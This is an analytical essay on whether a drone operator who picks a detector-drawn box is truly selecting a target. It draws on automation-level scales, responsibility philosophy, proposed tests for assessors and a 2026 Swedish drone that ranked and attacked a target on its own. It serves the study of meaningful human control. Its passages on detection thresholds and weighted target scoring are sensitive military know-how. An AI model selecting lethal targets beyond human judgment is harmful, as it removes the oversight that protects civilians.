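The drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any state could still block a binding text. For the next few years, a reviewer will probably have to judge these drones by the existing law of war and by national policies such as the directive.

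## Deciding whether picking a box is selecting a target

Picking a box almost certainly counts as selection under the US directive, however little of the decision the operator made. Even an operator who taps one of three boxes without looking at the picture would satisfy its wording. Someone judging the weapon needs a more demanding test. If selection means deciding to attack a particular object, the operator's pick may be such a decision, or it may only complete one that the software and the people who configured it had already mostly determined.

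### Where a filtered set falls on two scales

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

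A closed interface with several boxes is at level 3 if the detector has left anything out, and at level 2 if it hasn't. The operator can't tell which level applies from the boxes alone. For example, ten boxes over the invented road look like a complete set even when the armoured vehicle under its netting has no box.

The 2000 paper also separates analysing information from choosing an action. In an open interface, a detector does little more than analyse information, but in a closed interface its output also determines which actions are available. A manufacturer can truthfully describe the detector as an aid to perception, but a reviewer should still count it as part of the choice.

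*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly rates the autonomy of a weapon's targeting, trigger, navigation and mobility separately. It classes a Samsung sentry gun's targeting as autonomous because motion detectors find the target, even though the trigger is not autonomous. By that reasoning, a drone whose detector draws boxes around possible targets has partly autonomous targeting, even if a person picks every box.

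Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, devised a shorter scale for weapons in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). At level 1, a human deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target and a human must approve it. At level 4, the human has only a limited time to veto, and at level 5, no human is involved.

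Sharkey accepts level 2 only if the human judges whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, whether any listed target is permissible, and which one could be attacked with the least harm to civilians. These judgments take time and attention. The last is hard to make on the invented road at a threshold of 0.50, because the truck that could be attacked with the least danger to civilians isn't on the list.

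Sharkey rejects level 3 because people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The US government disagrees with Sharkey about much else, but Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's similar concession that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

Levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart on a drone because the number of boxes changes during a flight. If all but one of the boxed vehicles drive away, a list becomes a single proposal, although nobody has altered the weapon. An assessor should therefore distinguish a detector that has found only one vehicle from software that has compared several and shown the operator only the one it ranked highest.

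### Why a pick from a limited set can still be selection

People always choose targets from a limited set. A gunner sees only what the sight shows, and a commander often works from a target list that someone else drew up. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that software presenting a picture of the battlefield influences a commander's decisions, but that the same could be true of any information a person assesses. If such influence were enough to take the selection away from the operator, then soldiers who relied on a scout would not have selected their targets either.

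van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, set a much stricter standard. Humans should make all the moral decisions, and no autonomous behaviour by the machine should influence the outcome. Taken literally, a closed interface fails whenever it hides a truck that the operator would have chosen. But so would a camera that adjusts its own contrast, if the adjustment happened to make a truck harder to see.

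Van Diggelen and colleagues give three examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. An unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is closer to making its own decision. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound falls between the two. They say the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one depends on whether the machine has some freedom to interpret its orders. A detector has such freedom when it labels a bus as a truck, but in a closed interface the weapon does not attack the bus until a person agrees.

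The best argument that picking a box is selecting a target is that the operator can decline a box, so the software alone doesn't decide on the attack. But refusing one doesn't let the operator choose an object the detector missed.

An operator can still choose a target by repeatedly refusing proposals if the software offers another object after each refusal. Suppose it proposes objects one at a time in order of score, the threshold is 0.25, and the operator needs four seconds to judge each. The truck standing apart comes eighth, so the operator would need 32 seconds to reach and judge it. In the earlier example, a drone approaching the jammer leaves only 25 seconds, so the operator would run out of time before judging the truck.

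### How a filter differs from a narrow gunsight

A detector excludes objects based on what they look like, so it can box one truck but not another right next to it, and turning the camera may not help. With a gunsight, the excluded objects are those outside its field of view, and the gunner can see the edge of that view and usually turn the sight to include them.

Other equipment also sorts by more than position. A thermal sight doesn't show objects that are as cool as their surroundings. Israel's Harpy, a weapon in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar emitters whose location was unknown at launch, as InternetUA notes. A human scout who reports three trucks has sorted the scene by what the objects are, as a detector does.

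The comparison with the scout is the hardest to answer. A commander can ask the scout what else is on the road and how good the view was, and the scout may mention that something under a net looked odd. A detector with four classes can't answer those questions or report that something looked odd. The thermal sight is easier to distinguish from a detector, because an instructor can explain in a sentence what the sight hides, and a detector's omissions are rarely that predictable.

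The omissions are also harder to recognise. The fourth truck is visible on the operator's video, but the picture doesn't show whether the detector missed it, a filter hid it or the software blocked it as protected. An operator who assumes the software blocked it will think the truck is harmless. Gunners have no similar reason to think whatever lies outside the sight is harmless.

A designer could make the filter somewhat more like a gunsight by showing the operator how many detections it has hidden. On the invented road, a threshold of 0.50 would hide five. The operator would then know there was something else to look for, though the count couldn't include vehicles the detector never found.

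### Who shares the decision when someone else sets the options

In *Two Faces of Power*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) argued that researchers who study only open decisions miss part of how power works. A group that keeps a question off the agenda affects the result before anybody votes. They count this as power whether or not the group does it consciously.

An investigator who looks only at the operator's picks would miss how the developer limited them. The records would show that a person picked every target, but not that a developer had removed the fourth truck from the operator's options by leaving the detector's threshold at 0.50, perhaps without ever thinking about a road with civilians on it.

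Raymond Wolfinger (1971) and other critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that researchers can hardly study decisions that never came up. This is less of a problem when a weapon logs the detections it discards, though the investigator still needs the video to identify objects the detector missed.

However, someone can share in a decision without making it. The developer affected which trucks the operator could attack, but didn't decide to attack any of them and didn't know they existed. A superior who orders a unit to attack only vehicles plays a similar role. We would hold the superior responsible for a bad order, but we would still say the unit selected the vehicle.

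This reply depends on the operator's picks being hard to predict from the display. If operators nearly always pick the box that the software highlights, whoever designs the ranking controls the target, and the operator does little more than consent. A test officer can check this by showing the same scene to two groups of operators, with a different box highlighted for each group. Suppose 70% of the first group pick truck A when it is highlighted, but only 20% of the second group pick it when truck B is highlighted. Changing the highlight would then have changed the target for about half of the operators.

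### Picking without a reason

In *Picking and Choosing*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser (1977) give "pick" a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option. They pick when they want one of the options, don't mind which, and take one. A shopper who takes a can of soup from a shelf of identical cans has picked it.

If an operator wants to destroy a truck, sees three in boxes and takes the one nearest the crosshairs, the operator is picking in this sense. That can be acceptable if the operator has looked at all three and found no reason to prefer one, because the reason for attacking a truck then applies equally to each.

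An operator who hasn't checked the area around the trucks may be indifferent between them only because they don't know that one has a family beside it. The law of war requires feasible efforts to find out.

The most serious objection to calling every pick a selection is that the operator may have no reason to attack anything in the set. The shopper had at least decided to buy soup, but an operator who picks a box only because the detector drew it has let the class list and the network determine what counts as a target. Nobody then had a reason to attack that particular object, even though a person pressed the button.

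The operator might answer that the label was a reason. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) offers a way to test that answer. It distinguishes a justified belief from one that is true by luck, and describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that the person would no longer hold the belief if the facts were different. Suppose an operator attacks an army truck because its box is labelled "truck". If the operator would have attacked the bus just as readily under the same label, the operator's belief about the target was correct only by luck.

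Test officers can measure this by putting wrong boxes in front of operators. Let *p* be the share of boxes that contain a military objective, *a* the share of those that operators accept, and *f* the share of the other boxes that they accept. If they judge each box separately,

share of accepted boxes that contain an objective = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

On the invented road at a threshold of 0.50, *p* is one half. Operators who accept 95% of the objectives and 90% of everything else raise the share from 50% to only 51%. If they accept only 10% of everything else, the share rises to about 90%. When *a* and *f* are equal, the operators' judgment leaves the detector's share unchanged.

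If someone has tested the detector in the same conditions and found that 99% of its truck labels are right, an operator who knows this has a fairly good reason to believe that an object labeled as a truck is one. But the label gives no reason to think that the truck is military or that nobody is standing behind it.

### Whether responsibility needs alternatives

An operator who couldn't select the fourth truck may still be responsible for attacking one of the others. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) supports this with an example. Black wants Jones to perform some action and will force him to if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible, because Black had no effect on what he did.

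Two operators might both attack the truck beside the ambulance. The first prefers it because it is closest, and would have attacked it even if the fourth truck had a box. For this operator the filter is like Black, because it removed an option the operator would not have taken. The second wanted the fourth truck, which stood apart, but couldn't select it and settled for the one beside the ambulance.

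Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted as they did. The second operator attacked that truck instead of the fourth only because of the filter, but the filter didn't make the operator attack. The operator is therefore still responsible for judging that a strike beside an ambulance was acceptable, and whoever set the filter is responsible for the missing alternative.

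Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's example, partly because Black needs to know in advance what Jones will decide. The dispute matters less when a weapon's operator can decline, because the operator then has an alternative.

An investigator can rarely establish what one operator would have done with more boxes, but a test officer can estimate what a group would have done. Suppose 24 of 30 operators attack a truck standing apart from the others when they can select every object. Another 30 see the same road but cannot select that truck, and 27 attack a nearer truck while three decline to attack. The filter then changed the result for roughly 80% of operators. If only two of the first 30 had attacked the separate truck, the filter would have mattered much less, and the operators' own preferences much more.

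Devitt also describes an account of responsibility that doesn't depend on having other options. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven applied it to weapons, using John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of "guidance control". People have guidance control if they can reason about an action beforehand, change course for ethical reasons and reach the decision by their own thinking. An operator can meet these conditions with only one truck on the screen, but probably not with only two seconds to approve a box, even if the decline button works.

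In *Freedom of Choice* (1988), Amartya Sen points out that a person who fasts and a person who has no food both go hungry, but only the first has turned down a meal. Similarly, an operator who attacks a truck beside an ambulance when a safer truck was available accepts avoidable danger to the people in the ambulance. If the safer truck wasn't available, the same strike shows only that the operator thought the danger acceptable. The two strikes would look identical on video, so an investigator has to know what else the operator could have selected.

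Sen also objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because three dreadful options offer less than three good ones. The six boxes at a threshold of 0.50 contain three trucks close to civilians, two civilian vans and an ambulance. The operator would have a better choice with only two boxes if one held the truck standing apart.

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives another example, in which the options offered reveal something about the person offering them. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The boxes on a drone's display can similarly reveal something about the detector. At a threshold of 0.25, the operator sees a shed labelled as a truck and learns to distrust the labels. At 0.50, the shed has no box, so the display looks more reliable, although the same detector drew it and still labels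 the ambulance as a van.

### Five questions for an assessor

These arguments lead to five questions that an assessor can answer with evidence:

1. Does the operator know what the filter leaves out?
2. Can the operator attack something that has no box?
3. Does the operator have grounds of their own for attacking this object?
4. Is it practical to decline?
5. Who set the filter, and with what authority?

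For the first question, the assessor can show trained operators plain video and ask which objects the drone will box. Half of the objects should be ones it boxes, so that guessing gives 50%. Operators who score about 50% don't know which objects the drone won't box, even if the manual covers this. The assessor can answer the second question with the manual-marking test, counting only the attempts completed in the time available.

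The assessor can answer the third question well by measuring the share of wrong boxes that operators accept. The assessor can also have operators say aloud what they are attacking and why. An operator who says "Army truck, canvas cover, nobody near it" is describing the object, while one who says "truck, 82%" is only repeating the display.

Declining a target may be impractical even when the control for it works. A small attack drone may be unable to land safely with its warhead, so refusing every target can mean losing the drone. Operators also have a reason to accept a target if their unit counts hits. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of designs in which a person has too little time or information to intervene but is blamed for the system's faults.

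Records of past missions can help show whether an operator was checking the detector's proposals. If one proposed target in ten is wrong and an operator catches half of those, the operator will decline about one proposal in 20 on average. The chance of going 60 proposals without declining any is then 0.95^60, or less than 5%. An investigator who finds 60 approvals in a row should ask whether the detector was unusually accurate or the operator had stopped checking.

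Results from new operators may be too optimistic. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that continuous use builds trust until people hand responsibility to the system and turn their attention elsewhere. They expect success to push humans into a supervisory role and eventually into that of a "killswitch operator". Their paper is a forecast and reports no experiment on this, but the assessor still has good reason to repeat the test with experienced crews.

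Feldman and colleagues also describe a good answer to the fifth question. On ships with Aegis, a naval combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automated behaviour that the captain can activate. The people who set the limits know the mission, and the captain has the authority to put those limits into effect. If nobody has changed a detector's threshold since the developer installed it, nobody with that kind of authority has put it into effect.

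However, van Diggelen and colleagues point out that people who exercise control in advance have more time to think but less accurate information about the situation. For example, even a careful board can't know in advance where the ambulance will be parked.

The third and fourth answers matter most in deciding whether the operator has selected a target. The operator has done so, even from a narrow set, if they had grounds for the attack and a practical way to decline it. Otherwise, they have only approved the software's proposal. The other three help establish who is responsible for what the set left out.

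### Applying the questions to four cases

| Question | Operator draws the box | Closed interface, several boxes | Closed interface, one box | Swedish demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what is left out? | Detector's omissions matter less | Only with training | Harder, because rivals may be hidden | Unclear |
| Can go outside the set? | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, if the standby pilot takes over |
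| Own grounds for this object? | Usually | Depends on the operator and the time | For attacking it, but perhaps not for preferring it | Apparently not needed |
| Practical to decline? | Yes, by not drawing a box | Depends on time and pressure | Same, but refusal may end the mission | Only if the pilot intervenes |
| Who set the filter? | No filter on the choice | Developer or commander | Developer or commander, including any ranking | Whoever configured the mission |

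Drawing a box by hand is the clearest case of selecting a target, because the operator has to find the object before the software can follow it. The operator can still mistake an ambulance for an army truck. It is no longer such a clear case if the software can move the operator's mark to another object.

When a closed interface shows several boxes, whether picking one counts as selecting a target can depend on how the operator chooses. Suppose one operator compares the three boxed trucks, recognises the ambulance despite its "van" label and attacks the truck with the fewest people nearby. That operator is selecting a target, though whoever set the detection threshold shares responsibility for the fourth truck not being boxed. Taking the first box that appears isn't selection, even though the controls and the strike may be identical. A reviewer therefore can't decide from the design alone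 and has to consider the training, the time available and the test results.

A single box is more troublesome if the software has ranked several objects and shown only the first. Sharkey expects the human at level 2 to compare targets, but here the operator can only judge whether the one shown is worth attacking. Letting the operator ask for the next candidate would allow some comparison.

A single box can confirm a choice people have already made, as when an HX-2 crew flies the drone towards a target found by reconnaissance. If the operator checks that the box is on that target, people have selected it and the detector has only helped the drone find it again. If the box is on another vehicle and the operator accepts it without checking, the detector has replaced their target with a different one.

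### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. InternetUA, summarising a TechRadar report, adds that people had defined the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but didn't intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

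*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that developed the software, appears to describe the same event. The drone's computer estimated each detected object's position, scored the objects with a weighted formula, and passed the highest-scoring one to the steering software. The criteria could be configured for each mission. If a higher-priority target came into view during the flight, the system could respond without an operator.

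Scaleout doesn't publish the formula, but a simple made-up example shows how much the weights can affect the result. Suppose each vehicle's score combines the value planners assign to its class with the detector's confidence.

| Vehicle | Class value | Confidence | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.835 | 0.615 |
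| Command vehicle | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.810 |

The drone attacks the launcher when it uses the first pair of weights and the command vehicle when it uses the second. The person who sets the weights decides what kind of target matters but may never have seen either vehicle, and the software selects which object to attack.

If the map limited where the drone could strike, it could have greatly affected whether people selected the target. If people had drawn an area around one vehicle they knew was there, they would have come close to selecting that vehicle. But the drone found several objects and ranked them, so people selected the area and the criteria while the software selected the target. The Swedish drone found, selected and engaged targets entirely on its own, whereas CSIS's 2025 study found that AI-enabled systems in Ukraine typically did not.

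Hepworth and colleagues would probably object that this requires the wrong kind of human involvement. They argue that as robots become more capable, people should command them by setting intent, limits and acceptable risk, much as officers do with subordinates, instead of controlling each act. The people in Sweden arguably did some of this. But officers can trust subordinates with broad orders partly because subordinates understand the purpose and notice when an order no longer fits. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts. A weighted formula can't account for an attack having become pointless unless somebody has made that one of its criteria.

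With a pilot on standby, the test was at about level 4 on Sharkey's scale, if the pilot could have stopped the attack in time. Without a link to the pilot, the same system would be at level 5. Scaleout presents it as a drone for missions without a link, so a reviewer should assess it without the pilot. The demonstration also took place on a range, where organisers can control which vehicles are present, so success there is weak evidence of how the ranking would treat an ambulance.

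The engineering vehicle is not one of the three target types Scaleout lists, which are a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The organisers may have used it to stand in for a more valuable target, or the two accounts may describe different flights. The detector may also have mislabelled the vehicle, in which case its high rank came from that error. An investigator would need the log to find out.

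Authority over the filter could be even harder to trace once the drones are in service. Scaleout describes sending updated detectors to whole swarms of drones without manual intervention. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, a model trained in the desert can adapt to a city within a day. A commander who approved the target criteria on Monday could be using them with a different detector on Tuesday. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* promises a record of every version, so an investigator could identify the detector on a given drone. The investigator would still have to find out whether anyone with authority had approved that version for attacks.
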